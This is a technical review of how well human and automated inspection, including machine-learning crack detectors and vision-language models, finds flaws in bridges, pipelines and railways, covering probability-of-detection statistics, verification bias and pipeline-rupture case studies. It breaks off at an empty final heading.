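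Farronato, Avogaro and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test on bridges, reported in *Cracks in the Foundation*. They collected 12,896 high-resolution photographs, mostly of concrete bridges in Europe, and trained several kinds of detector on 70% of them. The best reached an average precision of 38.3% for drawing boxes around cracks and 8.9% for outlining them. The test photographs could come from the same bridges as the training photographs, though never from the same spot, so results on a new bridge might be worse.

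The detectors with these low scores may still have found most of the cracks. The score averages over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, whereas Kompanets and colleagues accepted 20%. Their detector, with its 90% detection rate, and the one that scored 38.3% could even be of similar quality, but comparing them would require scoring both in the same way.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about images, and owners might be able to use one without collecting training photographs. Farronato and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-VL, a family of models from China, by asking it to list the defects and their positions. The largest version had an average precision of 3.3% for cracks, less than a tenth of the best trained detector's score.

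The models appear better at naming damage than at locating it. *Can Large Multimodal Models Inspect Buildings?* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on photographs of damaged building façades. Gemini 3 Flash named 97% of the defect types present. When asked to draw boxes around the defects, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, found 53% of them, and only 36% of its boxes were right. GPT-5.2 Pro found 29% and Claude Opus 4.1 found 22%. The test images all came from categories of damage, so naming the type was easier than deciding whether a sound-looking wall had any damage.

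A vision-language model trained for inspection can still find fewer anomalies than an older design. *InspectVLM* (2025) compares one with a Faster R-CNN, the design that Kompanets and colleagues used. The Faster R-CNN found 43.7% of the anomalies, while the vision-language model found 19.8% despite being more than five times as large.

*CivilBench* (Yuan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models with multiple-choice questions about structural damage. The best model answered about 60% of the image-based inspection questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The test measures understanding, so its score indicates little about how many cracks a model would miss. Newer models have already replaced most of those in these studies, so the scores are also a poor guide to what current models can do. A bridge owner would still need a probability-of-detection (POD) curve for the particular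 version in use.

### Missing labels and missing sound steel

All these tests depend on people having labelled every crack in the photographs. If a crack is unlabelled, the test counts no error when a detector misses it and a false call when the detector finds it. *dacl1k* (2023), which introduces a collection of real bridge inspection photographs, reports that people in earlier labelling work often recorded only the most obvious defect where several overlapped, and left many cracks unlabelled under efflorescence stains. Its own labellers, who were civil engineering students, received a guide to these mistakes and corrected their labels after feedback.

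Farronato and colleagues set a limit on labelling errors. Engineers helped write the labelling instructions, and reviewers checked a tenth of the images in most batches, sending a batch back if more than 10% of the labels were wrong or missing. An accepted batch could therefore still have several per cent of its defects unlabelled. These labels are accurate enough to compare two detectors that each miss a third of the cracks, but a test using them could not show that a detector misses only 1%.

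The collection also excludes photographs with no defects. In a real survey, most photographs may show no defects, and the amount of checking a detector creates depends on how many false calls it makes on them. Like the POD test on steel bridges, the collection can't be used to measure that false-call rate.

Physical specimens could solve several of these problems. Purdue's painted specimens include some with cracks of known length and many with none, and 30 inspectors have already examined them. A team could photograph the specimens from several distances, without markings and without aiming the camera at the cracks, and run a frozen model on the pictures. The team could then compare the model's POD and false calls with the inspectors' on the same steel, and count the cracks that the model found but inspectors missed.

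## Records from pipelines, railways and other systems in service

Pipeline operators and railways inspect far more steel than any laboratory could, and they go back to examine many of the flaws their equipment reports. These follow-up checks provide evidence from real structures under working conditions. As with the bridge photographs, a weakness is that people mostly check places where an inspection has already reported something.

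### How operators check a pipeline tool

API 1163, the American Petroleum Institute's standard for qualifying pipeline inspection tools, calls for the vendor to state in advance a tool's probability of detection (POD), its probability of identification (the chance that the analysis labels a detected flaw correctly) and its sizing tolerance. ASNT describes the standard as performance-based, with validation against reference features of known size.

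The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Pipeline Transportation Safety Investigation Report P24H0018* (2025) gives the performance specification for a tool that uses sound waves to find cracks in gas pipelines. For the smallest crack covered, 2 mm deep and 50 mm long, the vendor, Baker Hughes, states a POD of 90% and a probability of identification of 80%. The measured depth should be within 1.1 mm of the true depth 80% of the time.

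A pipeline owner hears about a crack only if the tool detects it, the analysis identifies it as a crack, and its measured depth reaches the reporting threshold:

P(reported) = POD × P(identified) × P(measured depth ≥ threshold)

Suppose the threshold is 2 mm and measurements are as likely to overstate a crack's depth as to understate it. The chance that the owner hears about a crack exactly 2 mm deep is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%. For a 3 mm crack, the last factor rises to about 0.88 and the overall chance to 63%, or somewhat more if deeper cracks are also easier to detect and identify.

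After an inspection tool has run through a pipeline, the operator digs up some of the reported flaws and measures them by hand. Irth, a software vendor, describes the usual comparison, in which the operator calculates the share of the tool's depth measurements that fall within the stated tolerance and compares it with the specified share, for example 80%. A few excavations can't reliably show whether the tool meets its specification. If 15 depths out of 20 are within tolerance, the tool may well meet the 80% specification, because a tool with a true share of 80% would get 15 or fewer within tolerance in 37% of such checks. But a tool with a true share of only 60% would get 15 or more in 13% of them.

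Hand measurements have errors too. ROSEN's *Improving confidence in ILI data through in-field verification* describes a set of cracks for which more than 20% of the tool's depth measurements were out of tolerance. Allowing for a hand-measurement error of 0.7 mm brought the tool within its specification, and allowing for 3 mm made every point pass. Careless hand measurement requires a larger allowance, which can let an inaccurate tool pass.

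API 1163 has three levels of validation, and the least rigorous lets an operator reuse old excavations. The operator checks the new data for corrosion that crews measured and recoated years earlier. This also tests detection, because a known flaw that is absent from the new data is a miss. But crews usually knew about that corrosion because an earlier inspection had reported it, so it may be easier to find than the average corrosion flaw. US regulations still refer to the standard's second edition, from 2013, according to *The Third Edition of API Standard 1163, In-line Inspection Systems Qualification* (Cuervo and McQueen, 2022).

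### Ruptures that followed an inspection

In April 2024 a gas pipeline near Edson, Alberta, ruptured and caught fire. Baker Hughes had inspected it for cracks 18 months earlier. Software had marked more than 2 million places in the data, analysts had passed just over 600 of them to review committees, and the final report to the owner listed nine. The crack that later failed was among the 600, with an estimated depth of 3.2 mm. Three of the four senior analysts on the committee that reviewed it wanted to downgrade it. The fourth agreed after an unrecorded discussion, and the committee relabelled the crack as metal loss, which it did not have to report.

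The software served as a screening detector, and it detected the crack. A POD trial would have counted that as a hit, but the inspection system as a whole missed the crack. The tool had also detected a shallower crack field at the same place in 2013 and 2018. The committee did not look at those runs because the vendor generally avoids old data to keep from biasing its analysts. The Palisades reactor case, where analysts inherited one another's mistake, gives some support to that caution. At Edson, however, the three depth estimates together would have suggested a growing crack.

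In the Keystone oil pipeline, the inspection tool itself appears to have failed. The line ruptured in North Dakota in April 2025, spilling about 3,500 barrels, because of a fatigue crack that had grown through 79% of the wall. After a similar rupture elsewhere on the line, the operator had run ultrasonic crack tools through that section in April and September 2020, but neither run found a crack there. The US pipeline regulator's *Failure Investigation Report* (PHMSA, 2026) cites a calculation that the crack was already 30% to 50% of the way through the wall in 2020. The tool should have detected it, according to the vendor's specification.

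One missed crack cannot disprove a POD of 90%. Two independent inspections with that POD would both miss one crack in a hundred. But these inspections used the same kind of technology on the same weld, so whatever caused the miss in April may also have caused the one in September.

A tool can also find a flaw but underestimate it. Line 901, an oil pipeline in California, failed from corrosion in 2015, two weeks after an inspection. The U.S. Department of Transportation reported that the tool's measurements were off by as much as 40% in the area that failed, and that the operator had not analysed the data properly.

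### Automated track inspection in the United States

US railroads normally have to inspect busy main track by eye twice a week. They also run vehicles that measure track geometry, meaning the distance between the rails, their level and their alignment. Such a system can compare measurements with fixed limits, without machine learning, but the question is still how much human inspection it can replace, as it is for a screening detector.

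In April 2025 the railroads' trade association, AAR, asked to cut visual inspections to two a month in exchange for monthly geometry runs. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) instead allowed a reduction to one a week, under a five-year waiver open to all railroads. The agency had previously turned down Norfolk Southern, in 2022, and BNSF. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Automated Track Inspection Goes National* reports that a federal appeals court found the agency's reasons for refusing BNSF "arbitrary and capricious". Union Pacific and BNSF began using the new waiver in spring 2026, CSX in July and Norfolk Southern in August.

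Under the waiver, railroads must act on the most serious geometry defects as soon as they validate them and on all others within 24 hours, and an inspector must measure each defect on the track. A railroad must return to two visual inspections a week if the runs find more than 2 defects, or more than 0.1 serious defects, per 100 miles. In the first month, three of Union Pacific's routes exceeded the limit for serious defects.

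These limits apply to the condition of the track, not the quality of the inspection. If a worn sensor missed half the defects, the recorded defect rate would fall by half, making it easier for the railroad to comply. The agency has kept the right to run its own measuring vehicles over the same track and compare results, which could reveal such a fault.

Both sides in the dispute cite large differences in the number of defects found. The table combines figures from The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) and two analyses by the track workers' union, BMWED, *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) and *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026).

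| Data | Automated | Human inspectors | Defects counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF trial, two years | 4.54 per 100 miles (with reduced visual inspection) | 0.01 per 100 miles | Probably geometry only |
| Union Pacific, March to September 2026 | Over 200 | About 40 | Geometry only |
| CSX, April 2026, before its waiver began | 60 | 252, none of them geometry | All kinds |
| BNSF and Union Pacific, first month | About 454 | About 3,573 | All kinds |

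The railroads count geometry defects, which machines measure well, while the union counts all defects, including rotten ties and loose fasteners that geometry systems cannot detect, so all four rows can be correct. The union also says automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects. TTD's *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025) explains that figure as 6 of the 23 types of defect that railroads must look for, so it does not measure the share of actual defects, or of dangerous ones, that automated inspection can detect. Union Pacific replies that routine maintenance could safely deal with 96% of what its inspectors found.

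AAR argues that a failing tie or shifting ballast eventually changes the track geometry. That is plausible for gradual deterioration but less so for a cracked rail, which may break before the track moves. AAR (2025) also says that people are better at inspecting vegetation, frogs and turnouts (the crossing pieces and switches where tracks divide). Norfolk Southern reports that such areas improved in its trial because inspectors had more time for them.

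Derailment records do not yet show much about whether fewer visual inspections are safe. Union Pacific reports no track-caused derailments on its waiver routes. BMWED counts three derailments there in roughly the first month but does not give their causes, so the two statements may not conflict. Union Pacific also says it inspects more often than the waiver requires. Near Altoona, Pennsylvania, two trains derailed after Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect, but the railroad told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026). The Federal Railroad Administration pointed out in its decision that a railroad that keeps inspecting as before cannot supply evidence that fewer inspections are safe.

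### Why false calls come to light and misses do not

When an operator digs up a reported flaw and finds sound pipe, it learns that the tool made a false call. Operators don't dig where the tool reports nothing, so these digs don't reveal the flaws it missed. Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias.

Suppose a pipeline has 100 serious flaws. One tool reports 80 of them and makes 20 false calls, so when the operator excavates all 100 reported sites, 80% of the reports prove correct. A worse tool reports only 40 of the flaws and makes 10 false calls, so 80% of its reports also prove correct. Both tools have the same score in the operator's records, although the first has a POD of 80% and the second 40%.

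The same difficulty affects a trial of AI software that reads ultrasonic data from rails in China. According to Progressive Railroading's *AREMA solution center highlights connected rail ecosystems, better flaw detection*, two Chinese rail bureaus and a heavy-haul company tested Transit Pro Tech's software over 1,278 miles of track. The developer reports that it found 100% of major flaws, compared with 76.9% for a competitor's software, and produced about 73% fewer marks to verify. A rate of 76.9% is possible with as few as 13 flaws, 10 of them found. If there were only 13, finding them all would show only that the probability of detection is at least 79%, with 95% confidence. If the testers identified flaws by checking only the places that either system had marked, any flaw that both systems missed would also be left out of both detection rates.

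Even checks on reported defects can be ambiguous. CSX's inspectors could not confirm 33% of the defects its automated runs reported in April. Those reports may have been false calls, but track can also shift under a heavy vehicle and spring back before an inspector measures it.

### Random checks of silent stretches

The direct remedy is to check a random sample of the places where the inspection reported nothing. If an operator digs up one in ten of these pipe sections and finds two flaws in total, it can estimate that all of them together contain about 20.

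When flaws are rare, this takes a lot of digging. For example, a tool might report flaws in 100 of a pipeline's 10,000 sections, and excavation might confirm them in 80. The table shows what the operator could conclude, with 95% confidence, from digging up some of the other 9,900 sections and finding no flaws.

| Silent sections dug up | Flawed sections that could remain | POD shown |
|---|---|---|
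| 100 | 290 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 74% |
| 2,800 | 8 | 91% |

Few operators would dig up 2,800 sections of apparently sound pipe. They could learn more from each excavation by digging mostly where the detector's score fell just below the decision threshold, provided that they also sampled the other sections and corrected for the different sampling rates. Having an analyst review a random sample of the unmarked data is much cheaper, but it reveals only flaws that left a visible signal.

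A pressure test checks every section at once. The operator fills the pipe with water and raises the pressure above its working level, so that the largest cracks burst. A pipe that passes may still have smaller cracks. PHMSA suggests such a test could have provided an independent check on Keystone's crack inspections.

### Comparing two independent inspections

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method, capture-recapture, also works with two inspections of the same structure. Let n₁ be the number of flaws found by the first inspection, n₂ the number found by the second and m the number found by both. If the inspections are independent, the second should find the same share of all N flaws as it finds of the first inspection's flaws:

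n₂/N = m/n₁, so N = n₁n₂/m

Suppose a detector finds 80 flaws, an analyst working separately finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48, or 100. Together they found 92, so about eight remain. The detector found 48 of the analyst's 60 flaws, so its estimated probability of detection (POD) is 80%. This estimate doesn't require digging up sections where no flaws were reported.

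The estimate is too optimistic when the same flaws are hard for both inspections to find. Suppose there are 100 easy flaws, which each inspection finds 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each inspection finds 95 flaws, and 81.5 appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of 111, which would leave about two flaws undiscovered, but about 41 actually remain. The true POD is 63%, not the estimated 86%. This error is likely with pairs like Keystone's two ultrasonic runs. A second inspection based on different physics would be better, although the calculation would still omit any flaw that neither method can detect.

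The method is useless when the detector screens the data first, because everything the analyst finds is already on the detector's list. This makes m equal to n₂, so the estimated total equals the detector's count. At Ringhals, analysts read all the data during the first outage. That outage would have suited the method better if they had worked without seeing the detector's marks and if the reactor lid had contained flaws.

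Two inspections that look for different things cause the opposite error. CSX's inspectors found no geometry defects and its automated runs found only geometry defects, so no defect appeared on both lists and the formula would require dividing by zero. A railroad would have to apply the formula to each type of defect separately and run the two inspections close together in time. BMWED points to defects that inspectors found days or weeks after an automated run covered the same track, but some of those may have developed after the run.

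### When the data change

These methods estimate how many flaws past inspections missed. Conditions may be different at the next inspection, for example if a technician fits a new probe, an operator changes a pipe's coating or rain wets the track. ENIQ expects a qualified detector to perform in service as it did in its trial, but recognises that unfamiliar data will make performance worse. It proposes using the false-call rate as an early warning. Inspection data contain far more sound material than flaws, so a detector has many more opportunities to make a false call than to miss a flaw, and a decline in performance should show up first in the false-call rate.

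The invented ultrasonic signals used earlier to explain POD show when this works. The next table shows the effect of three changes, with the threshold kept at 40% of screen height.

| Change | POD for a 4 mm flaw | False calls per sound place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.04% |
| Background noise increases by 60% | 81% | 1.9% |
| All signals become 25% weaker | 42% | Almost none |
| A new kind of crack returns signals 30% weaker | 27% for the new cracks | 0.04% |

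Extra noise, which might come from a rough surface or electrical interference, would raise the number of false calls in 10,000 defect-free places from about 4 to about 186. As ENIQ expects, this would happen long before anyone could measure the change in POD.

Weaker signals do much more harm, even though they make false calls disappear. Signals could weaken because of a worn probe, poor contact with the metal, a thicker coating or the wrong gain. In photographs, mud or snow covering the steel could have the same effect. A new kind of crack does not change the false-call rate, because the sound metal has not changed.

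The Oak Ridge experiments produced both patterns with real ultrasonic data. One network marked defects in almost every defect-free image from a steel plate but marked none on a cracked pipe. Any operator would notice the first result, but one who watched only for a rising false-call rate would have mistaken the second for a clean inspection.

A fall in the false-call rate can mean that the detector has lost sensitivity, so operators should investigate it. This check works only if false calls are normally common enough for a fall to be noticeable. At a rate of 0.04%, an inspection of 1,000 sound places would produce no false calls about two times in three. Operators can also check the signals from welds and fittings, which appear on every run. If those signals weaken, the signals from flaws probably have too. Neither check would reveal a new kind of crack. For that, operators need random checks,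 a different inspection method or laboratory examination of failed parts.

Keystone shows how hard it can be to recognise an unfamiliar case. The plate edges at the seam met at an angle of 12 to 15 degrees, and the inner and outer welds were 3.7 mm out of line. PHMSA does not explain why the tools missed the crack. The seam's odd shape may have changed the echoes, but that is a guess.

### Detectors that report doubt

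Some detectors estimate their own uncertainty. ENIQ describes one kind, the Gaussian process, which calculates a prediction and a variance that measures its uncertainty. The variance usually grows as the data become less like the training examples. Comparing several trained models, as ENIQ suggests for qualification, gives a similar measure. The detector can then reject data with too much uncertainty and pass them to a person.

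This helps most when the new data look unlike the training data. A worn probe is more dangerous because it can weaken a crack's signal until it resembles sound metal, which is what the training data mostly show. The detector may then miss the crack while reporting low uncertainty. Models trained on the same examples can all make the same mistake.

Leaving out the flaws on which a detector gives no verdict can inflate its detection rate. If a detector finds 85 of 100 flaws, misses 5 and gives no verdict on 10, a developer who leaves out those 10 can report a rate of 94% instead of 85%. If analysts then find eight of the 10, the detector and analysts together have a rate of 93%, but the owner has to pay for the analysts' extra work.

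A fixed rule can be more reliable than an estimate of uncertainty when engineers know what lies outside the tool's range. At Edson, the crack inspection covered 191 of the pipeline's 205 km. The other 14 km had walls thicker than the tool's specification allowed, so the owner knew exactly where another method was needed.

### Requalification after a change

Developers want to use service records to improve their software. Baker Hughes has done this since its crack tool entered service, using excavation results and cut-out pieces of pipe to refine its algorithms and its guidelines for analysts. The practice is sensible, but it carries verification bias into the next version of the software. Excavations of reported flaws help developers reduce false calls, but they provide few examples of flaws the software missed.

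ENIQ asks for a version number, a description of how the developer manages revisions, and evidence of version control, so that everyone knows which software a certificate covers. The railroad waiver fixes the routes for a year at a time to keep the data consistent, but its conditions do not explicitly require a railroad to freeze its software or report each update.

An owner can limit the cost of retesting by running the old and new versions on the same archived recordings and examining only the differences. Suppose the new version finds all of 60 independent flaws that the old one found, and none of them was in the new version's training data. The owner can be 95% confident that the new version misses no more than about 5% of the flaws that the old one would find. If the old version's POD was 90%, the new one's could be as low as about 86%, unless it also finds flaws that the old one missed.

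If each of ten successive updates passed this test against the version before it but lost 5% of that version's probability of detection (POD), the POD would fall from 90% to 54%. Comparing every version with the one that originally qualified would prevent this, but the qualification body would need new flaws whenever the developer learned which ones the software had missed.

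## From detection rates to the chance that a structure fails

A POD curve describes a single inspection. To work out how likely a structure is to fail, engineers also need to know how fast cracks grow, how often inspectors will return, and whether a crack missed at one inspection will be missed again at the next.

### How often to inspect

Sherman and colleagues calculated how a fatigue crack would grow from the edge of a steel plate in a bridge that 1,000 trucks cross each day, each varying the stress in the steel by 3 ksi. The crack starts an eighth of an inch long and reaches its critical size, 1.3 inches, after 83.9 years. It takes about 50 years to grow to a quarter of an inch, nearly 20 more to reach three eighths, and about 14 more to reach critical size. If each truck varied the stress by 5 ksi, the crack would reach critical size in 9.9 years.

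Sherman and colleagues suggest that an owner who wants ten chances to find this crack could inspect every eight years. Those chances are far from equal, because the crack would still be shorter than three eighths of an inch at the first eight inspections. They doubt that visual inspection would find it reliably in the first 80 years, and they recommend a method such as magnetic particles or ultrasound. According to the POD curve from the Purdue trial, an inspector has only about a 54% chance of seeing the crack even when it is about to break the plate.

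The U.S. Air Force's *Damage Tolerance Inspection Methodology for Slow Crack Growth Metallic Structure* (2012) counts only the time after a crack becomes reliably detectable. Engineers assume that each inspection leaves behind a flaw just below that size, and they schedule the next inspection halfway through the time the flaw would take to become critical:

interval = ½ × (time to reach critical size − time to reach detectable size)

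For the bridge crack, a method that reliably finds quarter-inch cracks leaves a window of about 34 years, so the interval is 17 years. If the method reliably finds only cracks of three eighths of an inch or more, the window is 14 years and the interval is seven. An extra eighth of an inch on a90/95 more than halves the interval. The formula can't be used to set a useful interval for visual inspection, because the crack size detected 90% of the time at Purdue was 5½ inches, far beyond the critical size. When Sherman and colleagues used a toughness nearly twice as high for the steel, the critical size rose to 2.3 inches, but the crack took only about four years longer to reach it.

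If one inspection just misses a flaw, the next takes place with half the window left, and the one after that as the flaw becomes critical. The rule therefore guarantees only one inspection with time to spare. The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1530C(USAF)* treats half the window as the maximum interval and recommends a risk analysis to decide whether to inspect sooner. The US pipeline rule, in the text published by FindLaw, requires operators to recalculate a pipeline's remaining life before half of it has passed, and to allow for the inspection tool's POD and sizing errors.

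### What a clean inspection proves

An inspection that finds nothing makes every size of crack less likely, and usually large cracks most of all. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a crack of size a:

P(a | nothing found) = P(a) × (1 − POD(a)) / P(nothing found)

Suppose an owner has 10,000 similar bridge welds, 1,000 of them cracked. The POD values below come from the curve that Kompanets and colleagues fitted for their detector. The numbers of cracks and the chances of fracture are invented. The example assumes that an analyst correctly sorts all the detector's marks and that crews repair every crack it finds.

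| Crack length | Welds with such a crack | POD | Cracks missed | Chance of fracture before next inspection | Expected fractures without inspection | Expected fractures after inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 600 | 66% | 202 | 0.1% | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| 50 mm | 300 | 81% | 56 | 1% | 3.0 | 0.56 |
| 100 mm | 80 | 89% | 9 | 10% | 8.0 | 0.90 |
| 300 mm | 20 | 95% | 1 | 50% | 10.0 | 0.47 |

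The inspection clears 9,268 welds, of which 268 are cracked. The chance that a cleared weld has a crack is 2.9%, down from 10%, and the chance that it has a crack of at least 100 mm is 0.11%, down from 1%. Expected fractures drop from 21.6 to 2.1.

About ten long cracks account for nearly two thirds of the remaining risk, so the POD for long cracks matters far more than the average detection rate. If the detector actually found only 80% of the 100 mm and 300 mm cracks, it would miss about 10 more, and expected fractures would rise from 2.1 to 4.4.

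The answer also depends on how many cracks the engineer assumed at the start. If there were twice as many cracks of every length, the expected number of fractures after the inspection would also double. The engineer bases the assumption on growth calculations and experience with similar structures. Straub (2004), in a thesis on risk-based inspection planning, warns that models of fatigue and corrosion often contain major uncertainties.

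### When the same crack escapes again

A second clean inspection soon after the first would multiply each crack's probability by 1 − POD again, reducing expected fractures from 2.1 to 0.3. But if the detector missed the same 268 cracks, the second inspection would add no information and expected fractures would stay at 2.1.

If three inspections each have a POD of 90% and their misses are independent, the chance that a crack escapes all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three miss the same cracks, the chance is one in ten. In general, when each crack has its own chance m of escaping an inspection, the share that escapes all three is the average of m³ over all cracks. A few cracks with m close to 1 can account for most of that average.

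The two middle columns of the next table assume that a small share of cracks is impossible to find and that the others have whatever independent miss rate keeps the overall POD at 90%.

| Inspections | Misses independent | 1% of cracks undetectable | 5% of cracks undetectable | Same cracks missed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
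| 6 | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10% |

If just one crack in a hundred is undetectable, three inspections leave eleven times as many cracks undetected as a calculation that assumes independent inspections predicts, and further inspections barely help. Wintle, Sanderson and Schneider (2002), in *Industrial Member Report Summary 750/2002*, caution that the assumptions behind simple detection statistics often fail in practice.

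A frozen model is especially likely to miss the same crack again. Rerunning it on an old scan can't reveal anything new. A fresh scan differs slightly because the probe's position and the background noise vary, and that may be enough to detect a crack that scored just below the decision threshold. A crack that scored far below it, perhaps because the training data contained nothing similar, will probably be missed again. In its first 50 years, the bridge crack described above grows by an average of only 0.02 inches between inspections eight years apart, so several scans in a row could look almost identical.

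A missed defect eventually becomes easier to detect as it grows, provided that the detector responds to size, which the Oak Ridge ultrasonic network did not always do. The bridge detector did better at higher resolution, so moving the camera closer should also reveal some cracks that it missed before. A new probe angle is less certain to help, because a detector trained at one angle may fail at another.

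A second method based on different physics is the better remedy for a crack that returns a weak signal. If the signal is clear but is misread, a second reader may be enough. Cho, Lee and colleagues describe this arrangement for reactor steam generator tubes. Two teams from different vendors analyse the data without seeing each other's results, and a third team settles the differences. An owner could use detectors from two developers in the same way, but they might miss the same cracks if both were trained on the same few specimens.

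### Measurements of repeated misses

Some of the best evidence on human inspectors comes from a US Air Force study in the 1970s, in which 62 technicians inspected 43 cracked panels. Coppe, Haftka and two colleagues reanalysed its 2,603 results in *A Statistical Model for Estimating Probability of Crack Detection*. Simulated inspections based on crack size alone matched 55% of the individual hits and misses. A model that gave each technician a personal threshold size matched 78%, and adjusting for each crack's location raised that to 81%. They conclude that most of the variation comes from the technicians. The comparison favours the larger models, which had up to 105 adjustable parameters and were not tested on new data, but the gap is wide.

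Some cracks were hard for nearly everyone to find. In the part of the data that Coppe and Haftka print, all 12 technicians who inspected one 0.14-inch crack missed it, while six out of 13 found another that was only 0.01 inch longer. A second technician has a real chance of finding most cracks that the first one missed, but would probably have missed the 0.14-inch crack too.

Coppe and Haftka expect automation to remove much of the variation between inspections, which they consider an advantage. That is true if the detector is better than the typical technician. But variation also means that the next technician may catch a crack that the last one missed, and this chance is lost when every inspection uses a copy of the same frozen model.

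Jung, Kim and Lee (2023), in *Analysis of Reliability and Effectiveness of Repeated Inspections*, examined eddy current data and found that the benefit of repeating an inspection differed from what full independence would predict. They note that an automated system can't be biased by remembering its last result, as a person might be, but its successive measurements may hardly differ. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) later found that combining two dependent sets of inspections still reduced the uncertainty in POD, so dependent repeats can still be useful.

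No comparable measurement seems to exist for machine learning detectors. A laboratory could make one by having a new crew rescan the same specimens and counting how many of the detector's original misses recur. If misses were independent, a detector with a POD of 90% would miss the same flaws again 10% of the time. The measurement would again require a large number of flaws in the specimens. The April version of the commercial detector Box missed three flaws out of 40, so rescanning those specimens would have retested only three misses. Collecting 30 misses at that rate would take about 400 flaws. Without such a measurement, an owner has no good reason to multiply a detector's miss rate by itself.

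### How false calls affect safety

A detector's false alarms, like its missed cracks, can lead to a failure, because they can prompt needless repairs. According to Bismut and Straub, early work on POD assumed that such repairs could only make a structure more reliable. But repairs can do harm. Both large cracks in the I-40 bridge formed in repaired parts of a weld.

In the example of 10,000 welds, a false-call rate of 20% would produce 1,800 marks on sound welds. If analysts wrongly confirmed a tenth of them, crews would repair 180 sound welds. If one such repair in 200 led to a fracture, that would add 0.9 expected fractures to the 2.1 from missed cracks.

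Ignoring correct alarms could do more damage. If analysts, after dismissing hundreds of false calls, confirmed only 80% of the cracks that the detector had correctly marked, expected fractures would rise from 2.1 to 6.0. A trial of the detector alone would not reveal this problem, because the detector's POD would be unchanged.

An operator might raise the decision threshold to reduce false calls, but this also makes the smallest reliably detectable crack larger. An inspection interval based on the old size would then be too long. NTIAC suggests instead accepting a high false-call rate at first, then using a cheap, efficient second method to determine which flagged locations are cracks.

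### Setting the threshold by cost

Decision theory weighs the two errors directly. Let c_R be the cost of a repair and c_F the cost of leaving a serious flaw unrepaired. If a repair removes the danger completely, Bismut and Straub's rule is to repair when a reading s satisfies

P(s | flawed) / P(s | sound) > c_R × P(sound) / ((c_F − c_R) × P(flawed))

The left side is how many times more likely the reading is from a flawed structure than from a sound one. Their example is an electrical test for corroded steel bars inside concrete. A repair costs €5 million, unrepaired corrosion costs €50 million, and the chance of corrosion before the test is 5%. The right side is then (5 × 0.95)/(45 × 0.05), or 2.11. Repairing when the left side exceeds 2.11 is the same as repairing when the chance of corrosion after the test exceeds 10%, which is €5 million divided by €50 million.

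Corrosion makes the measured voltage more negative, and the rule puts the threshold at −0.31 volts. Under the distributions Bismut and Straub use, that threshold finds 71% of corroded structures and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The expected cost is €1.4 million per structure, compared with €2.5 million without the test. A threshold of about −0.25 volts, which other researchers had recommended, finds 90% of corroded structures but flags 29% of sound ones. Requiring a POD of 90% would therefore raise the expected cost in this case to €1.9 million.

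Different costs reverse that conclusion. The next table applies the same rule to the same test, with two invented changes.

| Situation | Best threshold | Corroded structures found | Sound structures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | −0.31 V | 71% | 10% |
| Unrepaired corrosion costs €500 million | −0.21 V | 97% | 49% |
| A perfect €0.5 million check precedes any repair | −0.21 V | 96% | 47% |

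The last row supports the low thresholds that developers of crack detectors choose, as long as the analyst who checks the marks keeps looking carefully.

The best threshold can also change from one inspection to the next. Bismut and Straub consider two successive tests of a structure that may corrode between them. If the owner does not repair after the first test, the best threshold for the second depends on the first reading, because a reading just short of the threshold is still evidence of corrosion. Using both readings this way lowers the expected cost to €3.7 million, from €4.2 million with the fixed −0.25 volt threshold. A detector that reports only "flaw" or "no flaw" discards this information. Storing the detector's scores would let analysts notice where the scores rise between inspections.

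*Fatigue Reliability and Optimal Inspection Strategies for Steel Bridges* starts from a minimum acceptable level of safety rather than a price on a collapse that might kill people, which many owners would hesitate to set. It simulates many possible histories of crack growth, applies each inspection method's POD, and looks for the cheapest method and schedule that reach the required level. The owner still has to choose that level, and a schedule that relies on several inspections will fall short of it if the inspections all miss the same cracks.

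## How far testing can certify rare misses

If one missed large crack could bring down a bridge, its owner may need a detection rate far above the 90% that engineers usually demonstrate. Repeating the inspection may not raise the rate enough, because each inspection can miss the same cracks. The owner then needs evidence that a single inspection misses perhaps one flaw in a hundred, or one in a thousand.

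### From 29 flaws to 2,995

The test that requires 29 hits out of 29 extends to any detection rate. If m is the highest acceptable miss rate, the tester needs the smallest number of flaws n for which

(1 − m)^n ≤ 0.05

For small m, the answer is close to 3/m, so cutting the acceptable miss rate to a tenth takes ten times as many flaws.

| POD to show with 95% confidence | Flaws needed, no misses | Flaws needed, one miss allowed |
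|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Even an excellent detector can fail these tests. One with a true POD of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of finding 299 flaws in a row. To pass nine times out of ten, a detector would have to miss fewer than one flaw in about 2,800.

Few owners could obtain that many flaws. The Purdue bridge trial had 70 cracks. NASA has a guide for inspecting spacecraft parts when engineers can't get even the 29 flawed specimens its standard calls for.

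The arithmetic also assumes that the detector stays fixed, that each flaw gives an independent result, and that the test flaws are a random sample of those in service. Freezing the model keeps the detector fixed. Independence is harder to achieve, because a detector may find or miss all the flaws in one specimen. A random sample is harder still, because nobody has a list of the flaws in service to draw from. If a tenth of them are of a type that specimen makers cannot reproduce, a detector that misses that type could find all 2,995 test flaws and still have a true POD of 90%.

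### The large flaw that the detector misses anyway

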